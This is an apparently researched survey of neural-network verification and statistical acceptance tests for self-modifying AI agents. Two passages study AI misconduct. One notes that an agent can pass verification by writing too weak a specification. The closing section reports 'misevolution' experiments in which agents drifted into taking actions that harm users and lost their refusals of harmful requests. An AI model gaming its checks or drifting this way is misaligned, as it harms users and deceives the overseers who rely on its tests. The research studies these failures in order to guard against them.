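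Testing four of the properties on all 45 networks and the other six on one network each takes 186 checks. These originally took from seconds to days, and some never finished. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that three tools now settle all 186, with a limit of 116 seconds per check. The property holds in 139 of the checks, and in the other 47 the tools found an input that breaks it.

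The competition runs every year on standard hardware. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports eight teams and 25 sets of problems. The 2026 edition had 13 tools and 30 sets. The 2026 winner, α,β-CROWN, combines sloping-line bounds with branch and bound. It settled 3,164 of the 3,373 checks in the main track, and the table shows some of its results.

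| Networks | Parameters | Requirement | Checks | Proved | Disproved |
|---|---:|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Drone controller | 275 | Flight stays stable across a range of states | 80 | 68 | 12 |
| Safety certificates for control tasks | 1,000–4,000 | Safe states lead only to safe states | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | Advice has the ten stated properties | 186 | 139 | 47 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | Slight changes to an image don't change its label | 200 | 123 | 0 |
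| Traffic-sign classifiers with mostly two-valued weights | 905,000–1.7 million | Same | 45 | 0 | 36 |
| VGG16, an image classifier | 138 million | Same | 18 | 18 | 0 |

A network's size is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. The vision transformers are nearly two thousand times smaller than VGG16, but they use operations that are harder to bound than ReLUs. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer checks. Those proofs may be unreliable, because ACT gave ten wrong answers on other problems, and the transformer set contains hardly any false properties that could expose a wrong proof.

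The kind of requirement matters too. Most of the large networks are image classifiers, and the proofs show only that small changes to particular images don't change the label. DeepFleet's smallest traffic model is well within the range of sizes in the table, but this requirement has no obvious counterpart that would show whether the cart's routes through a warehouse are any good.

Training a network to be easier to verify helps, but verification can still take a lot of computing time. Kaulen ran α,β-CROWN on six image classifiers trained this way, with 10,000 images for each and a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. The tool ran out of time on 2,994 of the 60,000 checks. For one kind of classifier, making the layers wider raised the number of unfinished checks from 658 to 1,433. The wider network labelled 85.4% of the test images correctly, but the tool could prove for only 60.3% that the label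 was right and would stay the same under small changes to the image.

### Rounding, motion and faulty verifiers

These proofs usually assume exact arithmetic, but the computer that runs the network rounds its numbers. In the small example, $u$ is exactly 0 at both ends of the range, so a rounding error could push it over the limit. Engineers can guard against this by proving a slightly stricter limit than they need. Ladner and colleagues note that even a counterexample near the limit may appear or disappear depending on the software that runs the network.

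Most of the checks also cover a single pass through a network, while a controller acts repeatedly. Extending the proof to a whole journey requires a model of how the vehicle moves. The drone problem includes such a model, a second small network that approximates the drone's flight. The proof uses a Lyapunov function, a kind of energy measure, to show that the motion settles down. If the real drone flies differently from the approximation, the proof does not apply to it.

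Verifiers also have bugs. In the main track of the 2026 competition, eight of the 13 tools gave wrong answers or failed to supply a valid counterexample. Their error counts ranged from one for α,β-CROWN to 955 for Agate, an early version whose developer traced many of its failures to a last-minute bug in how it wrote counterexamples. Vibecheck, which came second, had no recorded errors, although its developers had Claude Code write it over two months. The true number of errors may be higher, because the organisers generally discover a wrong proof only when another tool finds a counterexample. They want every tool to eventually output a proof that a separate program can check.

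### Proofs about generated code

A proof about generated code usually shows that if the program starts in a state that meets one condition (the precondition), another condition (the postcondition) will be true when it ends. In *From Verification Failures to Reusable Guidance for Coding Agents*, Zhai, Chen and colleagues (2026) had coding agents produce such proofs with K, a tool that represents a programming language as rules for how each instruction changes the program's state. K can run a program on symbols that stand for unspecified values, so one run can cover many inputs.

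One of their examples is a loop that adds $n$ to a running total $s$, lowers $n$ by 1, and stops when $n$ reaches 0. Suppose the total is currently $S$ and $n$ is currently $M$. The claim is that the loop will end with a total of $S+M(M+1)/2$. One pass changes the total to $S+M$ and $n$ to $M-1$. If the claim holds for the passes that remain, the final total is

$$(S+M)+\frac{(M-1)M}{2} = S+\frac{M(M+1)}{2},$$

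which is what the claim predicted. At $M=0$ the loop stops with the total unchanged, so that case works too. One line of algebra has covered every starting value from 0 up. A similar argument could show that the cart's retry loop makes at most $3-k$ more attempts after $k$ failures.

This form of proof applies only to runs that finish. A retry function that loops forever satisfies every postcondition, because postconditions apply only when the function returns. Anyone who relies on such a proof to replace control logic also needs a proof that the new procedure always stops.

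### A correct proof of the wrong requirement

Zhai and colleagues' agents wrote programs, specifications and proofs for HumanEval, a set of 164 small Python tasks. One function splits text into words at whitespace. Its original definition of whitespace included only 4 of the 29 characters that Python treats as whitespace. Even a logically valid proof that relies on this definition may not show how the function behaves on text containing any of the other 25. The repair was to list all 29 and compare the list with Python's own behaviour for every Unicode character.

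The rules that describe the programming language can also contain mistakes. An early version of the Python rules gave 1 as the remainder when 7 is divided by −3, but Python gives −2. Any proof that relied on that case would not have applied to Python as people use it.

A third error is proving the claim only for easy inputs. In a separate test, agents had to write specifications for 31 programs in a language where familiar operators had different meanings. For one loop, GPT-5.6 Luna wrote a claim restricted to $N \le 0$ under two different sets of instructions. K accepted both proofs, but a separate check of which inputs they covered rejected them. Given additional advice drawn from experts' diagnoses of earlier failures, Luna covered the full range for that loop but made the same mistake on another. With the advice, Luna's accepted specifications rose from 15 to 19 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's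 fell from 17 to 16, but either change could easily be due to chance.

An agent that writes both a candidate procedure and its specification can pass verification by choosing a specification that is too weak, even if it isn't trying to cheat. If acceptance requires a proof, someone other than the agent should therefore write the specification, or at least review it.

A language model may be able to help with the review. Zhai and colleagues prepared 12 pairs of proof packages, each with one sound package and one containing a deliberate defect. K accepted the proofs in all 24 packages. In one defective package, an extra rule skipped the faulty code and supplied the right answer directly. GPT-5.6 Sol found all 12 defects and rejected none of the sound packages. With so few examples, its true detection rate could be as low as 76%, and the researchers had chosen the defects. All 164 HumanEval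 packages also eventually passed an AI audit, but experts had developed the procedures on those same tasks, so the result is weak evidence for how well this would work on new tasks.

### Using the old module as the specification

If nobody can write a good specification for a module, the existing module can serve as one. An equivalence proof shows that the replacement gives the same result as the old module for every permitted input. This suits replacements meant to save time or money without changing behaviour.

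If a module is small enough, testing every possible input can prove that the learned version matches the hand-written one. Suppose the cart's retry function reads the bay number, the number of failures so far and whether the load sensor is empty. With 40 bays and between 0 and 3 failures, there are $40\times4\times2=320$ possible inputs. Running the hand-written and learned versions on all of them shows whether they agree, as long as neither uses any other information.

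The comparison has to include every change the module makes to stored state, as well as its decision. A new retry function might make the same decision as the old one but reset the failure counter, and the cart would then behave differently after the next lift. Zhai and colleagues apply a similar standard when an agent replaces a loop with one that makes a proof easier. The agent must separately prove that the two loops match, including their effects on the program's variables and on what runs next.

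Two neural networks will rarely agree exactly, but a verifier can bound the difference between their outputs. In the earlier example, suppose $x$ is the clear distance ahead, scaled from 0 to 1, and the old controller sets the cart's speed to $\mathrm{relu}(x)$ while the candidate sets it to $\mathrm{relu}(2x-1)$. Then $u$ is the difference between their speeds, and the proof shows that the candidate never drives faster than the old controller and is never more than 0.5 slower. This kind of comparison needs a requirement that refers to more than one network. VNN-LIB 2.0, a standard format for writing requirements that the competition adopted in 2026, allows this.

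A learned procedure that is fully equivalent to the incumbent has all the same faults and cannot improve on it. Equivalence is more useful when it is required only in the cases where behaviour should stay the same. The cart's owners could require identical behaviour everywhere except at bay 14, where the only requirement would be that the cart still stops after three failures. RegHarness's byte-for-byte check of new robot code is a crude version of this idea.

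### What can be stated formally for a language-model agent

Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, describe severe problems of scale and specification in verifying large models directly. They recommend concentrating proof on the parts of a system whose correctness people can define and check independently. In an agent built on a language model, the harness is the best candidate. A proof about the harness can treat the model's reply as arbitrary text and show that a rule holds whatever the model writes.

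| Requirement | What a proof about the harness could show | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Permission | The agent never opens a loading door without a recorded approval | Whether the person who approved it had checked the door |
| Budget | Model calls for one job never cost more than $2 | Whether the agent spent the money well |
| Order of actions | After every lift, the cart reads its load sensor before driving | Whether the sensor is right |

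Proofs like these depend on every action passing through the harness. A rule that blocks the "delete file" tool does not stop an agent from deleting files if it can also run shell commands. Vestrum's edit gate shows another limit. A proof could establish that Claude Code always writes down what a change must preserve before editing an existing file, but not that it has listed the right things.

Researchers have already proved permission rules for real software. Zhai and colleagues proved that six operations in Optimism, a blockchain network, fail as they should while the system is paused. The proofs apply only to inputs within declared limits and to one version of the underlying rules. They also assume unlimited "gas", the budget that normally restricts how much a program on the network can compute, so they don't cover what happens when gas runs out.

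Nobody yet has a satisfactory formal statement of requirements such as "answer the question the user meant to ask", "summarise the report fairly" or "choose a sensible plan". One set of problems in the 2026 competition gives an idea of how far away this is. It is based on the requirement that a chatbot admit to being a machine when asked, and on the risk of harmful medical advice. The researchers turned sentences into lists of 30 numbers and trained two small networks to recognise the relevant sentences. They then drew a box around each sentence and its paraphrases, and asked whether the network classified every point in the box correctly.

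The leading tools proved this for 418 of the 1,080 boxes and found counterexamples in the other 662. A counterexample may not correspond to any real sentence, and an unanticipated paraphrase may lie outside the box. Even a successful proof shows only that the network recognises the question, so the chatbot could still give a false answer.

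## How much test evidence does a replacement need?

Nobody can prove that a new retry procedure will lift more pallets in a real warehouse, so the owners have to rely on tests when deciding whether to install it. The number of tests they need depends on the size of the improvement, the risk of error they accept, and the number of other candidate procedures they test.

### Running both versions on the same jobs

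Suppose the cart's incumbent software completes 80% of its jobs and a candidate would complete 85%. In a paired test, both versions run the same recorded or simulated jobs. Each job scores 1 if only the candidate completes it, −1 if only the incumbent does, and 0 if both succeed or both fail. The average score estimates the candidate's gain, which here is 0.05.

Running both versions on the same jobs helps because a hard job counts against both. If exactly one version succeeds on 15% of the jobs, about 400 jobs give an 80% chance of detecting the gain, with a 5% risk of accepting a candidate that is no better. If each version ran its own random set of jobs, each would need about 700.

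The jobs also have to be ones that played no part in choosing the candidate. Wu and colleagues twice tried to replace an image classifier with a version that had trained for longer. Each time, they trained three variants, picked the one that did best on a set of development images, and compared it with the incumbent on 25,000 random draws from a separate pool. The first winner beat the incumbent by 11.7 percentage points in development and by 11.9 on the separate images, so it became the new incumbent. The second gained 0.43 points in development. On the separate images, it was right where the incumbent was wrong 401 times and wrong where the incumbent was right 405 times, so it did not replace the incumbent. Most of its development gain was probably luck, because the best of three similar scores tends to be a lucky one.

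The test also has to match what the owners are adopting. If a language model writes a retry program, tests of that program can justify installing it, but they provide little evidence about the next program the model will write. Before relying on the model to write all the cart's future retry programs, the owners would need to have it write many and test them all. Wu and colleagues make the same distinction between adopting one trained model and adopting the training procedure that produced it.

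### From the size of the gain to the number of pairs

Wu and colleagues' Statistical Gödel Machine (SGM) replaces the Gödel machine's proof of usefulness with a statistical test. One version of the test uses Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far the average of independent, bounded scores is likely to stray from its true value. The test accepts a candidate if its average score over $n$ pairs exceeds

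$$\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(1/\alpha)}{n}},$$

where $\alpha$ is the error level, the highest acceptable chance of adopting a candidate that is no better than the incumbent.

Now suppose the candidate has a true gain of $\mu$, and the owners want at most a probability $\beta$ of missing it. Hoeffding's inequality also says that the candidate's average will be at least $\mu-\sqrt{2\ln(1/\beta)/n}$ with probability $1-\beta$. The candidate therefore passes if $\mu$ is larger than the two margins added together, and solving for $n$ gives

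$$n > \frac{2}{\mu^2}\left(\sqrt{\ln(1/\alpha)}+\sqrt{\ln(1/\beta)}\right)^2.$$

For a gain of 0.05, an error level of 5% and an 80% chance of success (the test's power), the test requires about 7,200 pairs. The average score would then have to exceed 0.029. Because $\mu$ is squared, a gain of 0.10 requires only 1,800 pairs, but a gain of 0.01 requires 180,000.

These numbers are much higher than the 400 jobs mentioned earlier because Hoeffding's inequality allows for the worst case, in which the two versions disagree on every job. An exact test ignores ties and counts only wins and losses. If the candidate is no better than the current version, it has at most an even chance of winning each remaining job, so we can calculate how often luck alone would produce so many wins. Wu and colleagues used this test on the image classifier. The test needs fewer pairs when the versions usually agree,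 but it still needs a minimum number. A candidate that is no better can win four tasks out of four one time in sixteen, or about 6% of the time, so no result on four tasks, the number in *MOSS*'s experiment, could pass the test at 5%.

Both tests require the owners to fix the number of pairs beforehand and look at the result once. If they checked after every batch and stopped at the first pass, a useless candidate would get many chances to pass by luck. SGM's other test allows repeated checks by treating the evidence as a series of bets. It starts with an imaginary $1 and stakes 20% of the current capital on the candidate in every pair. A win multiplies the capital by 1.2, a loss by 0.8, and a tie leaves it unchanged. If the candidate is no better than the incumbent, the capital doesn't grow on average, and by Ville's inequality it has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching $20. The owners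 can therefore accept the candidate whenever the capital reaches $20, however often they have checked.

An average gain can hide rare disasters, as Wu and colleagues acknowledge. A candidate that completes 5% more jobs but hits someone once in 5,000 jobs could pass every test described so far. To be 95% confident that collisions are rarer than that, the owners would need about 15,000 collision-free test jobs.

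### Weighing repairs against new failures

People usually design a candidate to fix particular failures, and it may break things that used to work. Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*, propose an acceptance rule that measures the two effects separately. If the incumbent fails on a share $Z$ of tasks, the overall change in performance is

$$Z \times (\text{mean gain on failed tasks}) + (1-Z)\times(\text{mean change on tasks that succeeded}).$$

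The first of the rule's two gates requires the first term to reach a minimum, $\lambda$. The second limits the average size of the change on previously successful tasks to $\delta$. In the worst case, all of that change is loss, so a candidate that passes both gates is certain to be an improvement if

$$\lambda > (1-Z)\delta.$$

Suppose the incumbent fails 20% of the time and the rule allows an average change of 0.03 on the tasks that used to succeed. The failed tasks must then contribute more than $0.8\times0.03=0.024$ to overall performance. They make up a fifth of all tasks, so the candidate must gain more than $0.024/0.2=0.12$ on them on average.

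This calculation assumes the owners know the true values. When the owners estimate them from tests, Cai and colleagues add a margin for the error in each estimate. If the first term could be off by 0.01, the failure rate by 0.02 and the change on old successes by 0.01, the required contribution rises to $0.01+0.82\times0.04=0.043$, which requires a gain of about 0.21 on the failed tasks.

The second gate is hard to measure when an agent's results vary from run to run. If an agent succeeds on a task 90% of the time, its result will differ from an exact copy's in 18% of single-run comparisons, so detecting a real change requires running each task several times. Cai and colleagues also weight each task by its chance of failure, because the same task may fail on one run and succeed on another.

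The rule can reject good candidates. It limits the size of the change on old successes, whatever its direction, so an improvement there counts against a candidate. It also rejects every candidate when the incumbent is already good enough. With an allowed change of 0.03, no candidate could replace an incumbent that fails on less than 2.9% of tasks, even by fixing every failure. Cai and colleagues therefore offer a second rule, which uses evidence of each candidate's actual losses instead of assuming that it loses as much as the limit allows.

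### Small losses that add up

An acceptance rule that works well once can fail with repeated use. If twenty useless candidates each have an independent 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is $1-0.95^{20}$, or 64%.

A rule that tolerates small losses can also cause drift, as with the cart that lost half a percentage point at each replacement. Researchers who study drug approval call this bio-creep, because each new drug may be slightly less effective than the last one approved. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) examines whether bio-creep could happen to diagnostic software that its maker keeps updating.

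An update was acceptable if neither sensitivity (the share of sick patients detected) nor specificity (the share of healthy patients cleared) fell by more than 5 percentage points and at least one of them rose. In one simulation, each update lowered one measure by 2.5 points and raised the other by 1.25, and the measure that fell alternated. Each update was acceptable compared with the version before it, but every two updates lowered both measures by 1.25 points.

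Feng and colleagues compared several policies. Comparing each candidate with the original version prevents bio-creep, but the software can then lose any improvement it has made since. Their own policy requires a candidate to be acceptable compared with every version approved so far. It makes these comparisons from oldest to newest and stops at the first failure. To be approved, a bad candidate must pass the comparison with the first version to which it is truly unacceptable, so each comparison can use the full error level without making a bad approval more likely. The policy also limits the expected number of bad approvals to 0.2 in any window of 15 rounds.

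The table gives sensitivity in four simulations, each averaged over 50 runs. The first two columns are for the final version, and the other two are averages over the whole period.

| Policy | Updates slowly get worse | Updates get better and worse in turn | Each update is a large improvement | Updates learn from more and more data |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Keep the original | 78.8% | 69.7% | 68.2% | 57.4% |
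| Compare with the latest version | 71.5% | 80.1% | 77.1% | 84.0% |
| Compare with the original | 77.9% | 74.9% | 77.9% | 84.5% |
| Compare with all approved versions | 77.8% | 79.9% | 75.3% | 82.5% |
| Accept everything | not shown | 71.1% | 79.0% | 92.2% |

Comparing with all approved versions was the only updating policy that did well in both of the first two columns. In the last two, where most updates were improvements, accepting every update worked best, because the other policies delayed updates until there was enough evidence. How strict a rule should be therefore depends on how good the candidates usually are, which the owners may not know when they write the rule.

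### An error budget for the whole series

SGM avoids bio-creep on its chosen measure by requiring each candidate to be strictly better than the incumbent. To deal with repeated testing, it gives the whole series one error budget, $\delta$, and spends part of it on each test. Let $\alpha_k$ be the error level of test number $k$. Wu and colleagues' theorem has three conditions:

1. The system sets $\alpha_k$ before it sees any results of test $k$.
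2. Given everything that happened before the test, a candidate that is no better than the incumbent passes with probability at most $\alpha_k$.
3. The levels $\alpha_1,\alpha_2,\alpha_3,\ldots$ never add up to more than $\delta$.

The chance of even one false adoption in the whole series is then at most $\delta$.

To prove this, let $F_k$ be the event that test $k$ leads to a false adoption. By the second condition, the probability of $F_k$ is at most the expected value of $\alpha_k$, which may itself depend on earlier results. The chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their chances, so

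$$P(F_1 \text{ or } F_2 \text{ or } \ldots)\le\sum_k P(F_k)\le E\left[\sum_k\alpha_k\right]\le\delta.$$

The tests don't have to be independent, so each candidate can build on the last one and the agent can use everything it has learned from earlier tests to propose the next change. If the measure of performance stays the same and the system installs exactly what it tested, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ every adoption is a real improvement, so the incumbent never gets worse on that measure. The theorem doesn't guarantee that any candidate will pass, because a rule that rejects every candidate also satisfies it.

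One way to divide a budget of 0.05 is to set $\alpha_k=0.05/[k(k+1)]$. These levels add up to 0.05 over an infinite series, because $1/[k(k+1)]=1/k-1/(k+1)$ and all the terms after the first cancel. Each test uses part of the budget, whether it succeeds or fails. The table shows the number of pairs Hoeffding's inequality requires for 80% power.

| Test number | Error level | Pairs for a gain of 0.05 | Pairs for a gain of 0.01 |
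|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0.025 | 8,100 | 203,000 |
| 10 | 0.00045 | 13,100 | 327,000 |
| 100 | 0.000005 | 18,200 | 454,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.00000005 | 23,100 | 577,000 |

The budget itself doesn't add very much testing, since the thousandth test needs less than three times as many pairs as the first. Shrinking improvements add far more, because a gain one-fifth as large takes 25 times as many pairs to detect. An agent that makes its big improvements early may soon be unable to run enough pairs to test the small ones that remain.

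If the owners know how many candidates they will test, they can divide the error budget equally among the tests. With twenty tests, each gets a significance level of 0.0025 and needs about 11,000 pairs to detect a gain of 0.05.

### What the budget achieved in experiments

Wu and colleagues first tested SGM on a small problem with a known answer. A program estimated 36 integrals by dividing each into intervals, and the system could change the number of intervals. Performance was the share of estimates close enough to the true value. Each run had 40 rounds, and each candidate first went through a quick screening test on eight tasks.

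When the system adopted every candidate that passed the screening, 76.5% of 2,000 runs included a false adoption, and each of those runs adopted at least one harmful change. When SGM's full test followed the screening, none of the 2,000 runs included a false adoption. Final performance rose from 75.8% to 77.7%. This gain was small given how common false adoptions were without the full test, probably because later rounds often corrected them. SGM used 8.9 times as many evaluations as screening alone.

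The error budget did not cause this improvement. A simpler rule that gave every full test a 5% error level also had no false adoptions, reached the same 77.7% and used slightly fewer evaluations. When the researchers required more accurate estimates of the integrals, even the quick screening made no mistakes. All three methods then reached 61.0%, and SGM used three times as many evaluations as screening alone.

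A second set of experiments used artificial candidates that were useful, useless or harmful. In the table, the "larger gain" is the size of the best improvements available, and utility is the total effect of all the changes a run adopted.

| Larger gain | Rule | Runs with a false adoption | Useful changes adopted per run | Final utility |
|---:|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.25 | 5% for every test | 3.95% | 5.36 | 1.303 |
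| 0.25 | SGM | 0.15% | 5.03 | 1.254 |
| 0.10 | 5% for every test | 3.95% | 1.30 | 0.121 |
| 0.10 | SGM | 0.15% | 0.32 | 0.031 |

SGM made fewer mistakes but ended with lower utility in both cases and in two others the researchers tried. When the gains were small, it achieved only a quarter as much as the simpler rule. The mistakes it prevented were mostly harmless, since nearly all of the simpler rule's false adoptions made no difference and at most one run in 2,000 adopted a harmful change. Preventing useless changes may still be worthwhile if each one adds code that someone has to maintain, but utility in these experiments didn't account for maintenance.

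The simpler rule's error rate also stayed far below the 64% calculated earlier. A typical run had about twelve useless candidates, and the screening stopped about two-thirds of them. The full tests let through only about 1% of the rest, well below their nominal 5% level. An error budget would matter more in a longer series, or with tests whose actual error rate is closer to their nominal level.

### Why a long series slows down

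When the number of pairs per test is limited, lowering the error level makes good candidates less likely to pass. Wu and colleagues calculated this effect for a candidate with a gain of 0.10 and a maximum of 512 pairs, assuming every pair has a winner. The last column shows the best that any test could do under the same conditions.

| Test | Chance of passing SGM's test | Chance of passing the best possible test |
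|---|---:|---:|
| A single test at 5% | 28.7% | 73.3% |
| First in a series | 23.6% | 62.0% |
| Second | 15.1% | 44.8% |
| Tenth | 4.6% | 14.6% |
| Fortieth | 1.0% | 4.0% |

SGM's test caused much of its trouble. Staking 20% of the capital on every pair is too much for a gain of 0.10, because the losses slightly outweigh the wins in the long run. But even the best possible method would miss this candidate 85% of the time by the tenth test, so the series needs more pairs as well as a better test.

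Wu and colleagues also prove that adoptions eventually stop if each test uses at most a fixed number of such pairs. Under that limit, a good candidate's chance of passing is at most a fixed multiple of a useless one's. Because the error levels add up to a finite total, the expected number of adoptions is also finite. For 512 pairs, the multiple could be as large as $2^{512}$, so the theorem gives no useful estimate of when adoptions will stop.

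Feng and colleagues avoid this decline by limiting errors within a moving window. Once a test leaves the window, the policy can reuse that test's share of the error allowance. This removes the lifetime guarantee, because a policy that permits 0.2 expected errors in every 15 rounds could permit many over several years. For makers who want both lasting control and quick approvals, Feng and colleagues suggest a full review by experts every couple of years, with an automatic policy handling the updates in between.

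A series can also stall because the agent no longer produces good candidates, which more testing won't fix. Cai and colleagues distinguish this from a shortage of test data. If each attempt has a 10% chance of producing a candidate that meets the acceptance rule's requirements, ten independent attempts have a 65% chance of producing at least one, and no acceptance rule can raise that chance. If the agent produces suitable candidates but none pass, the tests need more data.

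*Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (Sengupta, 2026) shows how hard it is to find the resources for such tests with a real coding agent. The agent, SEA, has an SGM-style gate for changes to its harness. The gate divides its error budget over an endless series of tests, and after about the fiftieth it leaves more for each test than the schedule above does. It also subtracts a penalty for the effect a change may have on the agent's future tasks. However, if the owners set the formula's allowance for a small loss above zero, the gate no longer requires a strict improvement, and losses could add up as they do in bio-creep.

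Sengupta ran SEA on 52 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, which asks agents to fix real software bugs. With GPT-5.5 as the model, a control version with all the learning methods switched off solved 29 tasks. A version with only the harness gate switched on solved 36, but the gate had accepted no changes, so this was a second run of the control. The full system solved 34. Sengupta credits the learning methods with the five extra tasks over the first control run, but the two control runs differed by seven. With GLM 5.2 as the model, the number of tasks solved rose from 24 to 28, also in single runs.

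The full system ran without the harness gate because each round of the gate's tests took about 90 minutes, compared with about seven for the other learning methods combined. The study therefore provides no evidence about what the gate does when it accepts a change. With 52 pairs, Hoeffding's test at 5% would pass only a candidate that solved at least 18 more tasks than the incumbent. Sengupta says the individual statistical methods are sound but does not prove that combining them in a self-changing agent is safe.

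### Using the same test data again

New test tasks take a lot of work to produce, so developers often reuse a test set, as *Self-Harness* does. After enough rounds, the agent may propose changes that help only on those tasks.

SGM can reuse a large pool if it makes new random draws from it after fixing each candidate. For example, the image classifier's two tests both drew from the same 49,968 images. Wu and colleagues prove that the error level holds even if the agent has seen earlier results for some of the images. But the conclusion covers only performance on the pool. If the agent has gradually adapted to those images, the test may correctly report an improvement that doesn't extend to other images. The system also can't count an old set of draws as new evidence, or add more draws because a candidate narrowly missed the threshold.

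The alternative is to limit which procedures the agent can adopt. Suppose the cart's retry procedure is a table that says "retry" or "stop" for each of the 320 possible inputs described earlier, so there are $2^{320}$ possible tables. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 45,000 random test jobs are enough to measure the success rates of all these tables simultaneously to within 5 percentage points, with 95% confidence. The agent can then try as many tables as it likes on the same jobs. With the same 95% confidence, every table that beats the incumbent by more than 10 points on those jobs has a higher true success rate.

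This works because the owners fixed the set of possible tables before looking at the data. If the agent could keep adding new inputs to the table, no number of test jobs would be enough for all the tables it might eventually write. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025) prove a general version of this limit in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*. They measure how flexible a set of classifiers is by its VC dimension, the largest number of examples the set can label in every possible way. For classifiers that divide a line into "yes" and "no" regions with a polynomial, each extra degree adds one to the VC dimension.

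Their theorem says that some finite number of examples is enough for a self-modifying agent to learn reliably, whatever distribution the examples come from, if and only if all the classifiers it could reach by changing itself have a finite combined VC dimension. An agent that raises the degree of its polynomial whenever this improves its score can lose that guarantee, even though each change looks sensible.

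Wang and colleagues propose a different rule from Cai and colleagues' but also call it "Two-Gate". One gate requires a clear improvement on validation data, and the other keeps every candidate inside a set whose VC dimension has a fixed limit. The owners can reuse the validation data, provided they choose the set and the thresholds without looking at it. The rule also limits the number of adoptions. If the error rate starts at 30%, the best classifier in the set has an error rate of 10%, and every adoption must lower the true error by at least 2 percentage points, there can be at most ten adoptions.

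The theorem is about guarantees that hold for every possible kind of data. As the researchers point out, large neural networks often do well on new examples even when such guarantees would be useless. An agent that crosses the boundary may therefore still improve. The rule is also difficult to apply to a whole agent, because nobody has a practical way to calculate the VC dimension of everything a coding agent could become by rewriting its prompts, tools and code. Limiting each part separately may not limit the combination.

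### When the tasks change

All of these guarantees hold only if the test tasks resemble the ones the agent will face. A retry procedure that passed its tests in summer may have to handle different pallets in winter, and a large original test sample does not protect against that change.

If the change is small, the owners can allow for it. Cai and colleagues take the improvement that their rule guarantees over a series and subtract the total shift in the mix of tasks. If 3% of the cart's jobs change to a different kind, its overall success rate could fall by up to 0.03. A guaranteed gain of 0.05 would shrink to 0.02, and another shift of that size would eliminate it.

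Adopting a replacement can itself change which jobs the agent gets. If a new retry procedure handles crooked pallets well, the warehouse may start sending the cart more of them. Sengupta's gate includes a correction for this, but it depends on how strongly the agent's changes affect its tasks, which the agent can't reliably measure while it runs. Even if the jobs stay the same, the new version will fail on different ones than the old version did, so Cai and colleagues' rule needs new data on failures and successes after every adoption.

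Feng and colleagues simulated tasks that keep changing. Their policy made almost no mistakes when every version's performance rose and fell over time but the ranking of the versions stayed the same. When the ranking also changed, an update that was worse on average looked better at certain times. The policy approved some of these updates, and average sensitivity fell to 68.7%, compared with 71.2% for keeping the original version throughout. More data from earlier periods would not have solved the problem, because those results no longer showed which version would do better next.

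## What can drift while every replacement passes its test?

The statistical guarantees apply only to one stated measure, on tasks like those in the test, and only while the test stays the same. An agent can meet them and still get worse at something the test leaves out. Two changes that are harmless separately can also be harmful together. If the test changes between replacements, two replacements can each truly improve the agent's score on the test used at the time and still leave the agent worse than it was at the start.

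### What the test leaves out

Suppose the warehouse's acceptance rule counts only completed jobs and collisions. A new retry procedure completes more jobs because the cart waits in front of the fire door, where it has room to turn. The procedure passes, and so does a later version that keeps the cart there longer. The test would give the same result however long the cart blocked the door, whereas in bio-creep the test detects small losses but allows them.

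In the same way, language-model agents can lose their tendency to refuse harmful requests. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) calls the unintended, harmful results of an agent's changes to itself "misevolution", and looks for them after changes to the agent's memory, model, workflow and tools.

A test that only counts fixed bugs would miss a drop in how often a coding agent refuses harmful requests. One memory experiment found such a drop in SE-Agent, which writes down strategies from its past work. The researchers ran it on Qwen3-Coder-480B, with fixed weights, and let it work on bugs from SWE-bench Verified for three rounds. They then asked it to write harmful code. It refused 99.4% of the requests without the stored strategies, but only 54.4% with them in its prompt. The share of requests that succeeded rose from 0.6% to 20.6%.

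In a second memory experiment, seven models read records of past cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance before handling a new one. The records linked high ratings to a shortcut, such as offering a refund. On average, the models took an action that harmed the user or the business in 71.8% of cases, and they never did so without the records. But the researchers wrote the 40 cases by hand, so the result doesn't measure how often agents acquire such misleading memories.

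Researchers simulated 100 rounds of customer service in which an agent built up its own memory. Its answers to ten test requests stayed about equally safe until round 60, when they suddenly got much worse. The agent had recently granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating for it, according to the logs. Changes to model weights caused a more gradual decline. Two 7-billion-parameter Qwen models trained for 200 steps on coding problems they set themselves, and their safety scores drifted downwards as training went on. Regular safety tests could catch a gradual decline early, but they would miss a sudden one until the next test.

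The workflow experiment comes closest to a replacement that passed its test, because a program called AFlow chose the new workflow by its score on HumanEval's programming tasks. AFlow started with a single call to Qwen2.5-72B and searched for a better workflow over 20 rounds. The workflow it chose made three separate attempts at each task and then picked one. With this workflow, the refusal rate for harmful coding requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%, and the share of those requests that succeeded rose from 54.4% to 83.1%.

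The last step of the new workflow sometimes selected a more detailed answer that was also more harmful, although nothing in the workflow looks dangerous. It may also have passed over refusals because they were less detailed. If each of the three attempts refused independently 36.3% of the time, and the last step chose any answer over a refusal, the workflow would refuse only when all three attempts did, or $0.363^3$ = 4.8% of the time. Attempts at the same request aren't independent, but the calculation shows how a step that helps with programming could remove most refusals without any change to the model.

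The tool experiments are weaker evidence of drift. Agents did 25 harmless jobs, for which they could write tools, and after each one a similar job with a security risk, such as unpacking an archive that contained a malicious file path. On average, they handled 65.5% of the second jobs unsafely. Shao and colleagues did not compare these agents with agents that wrote new code for the second job, so we can't tell how much of the risk came from reusing tools.

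They also tried simple repairs. They told the agent to treat its memories as references, not rules, and told the last step of the workflow to consider safety when choosing an answer. For the weights, they added a short round of safety training. The table shows that each repair helped but none restored the original behaviour.

| What changed | Measure | Before | After | With the repair |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
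| Coding agent's memory | Harmful requests refused | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Records of past cases | Harmful actions taken | 0% | 71.8% | 51.4% |
| Workflow | Harmful requests refused | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |
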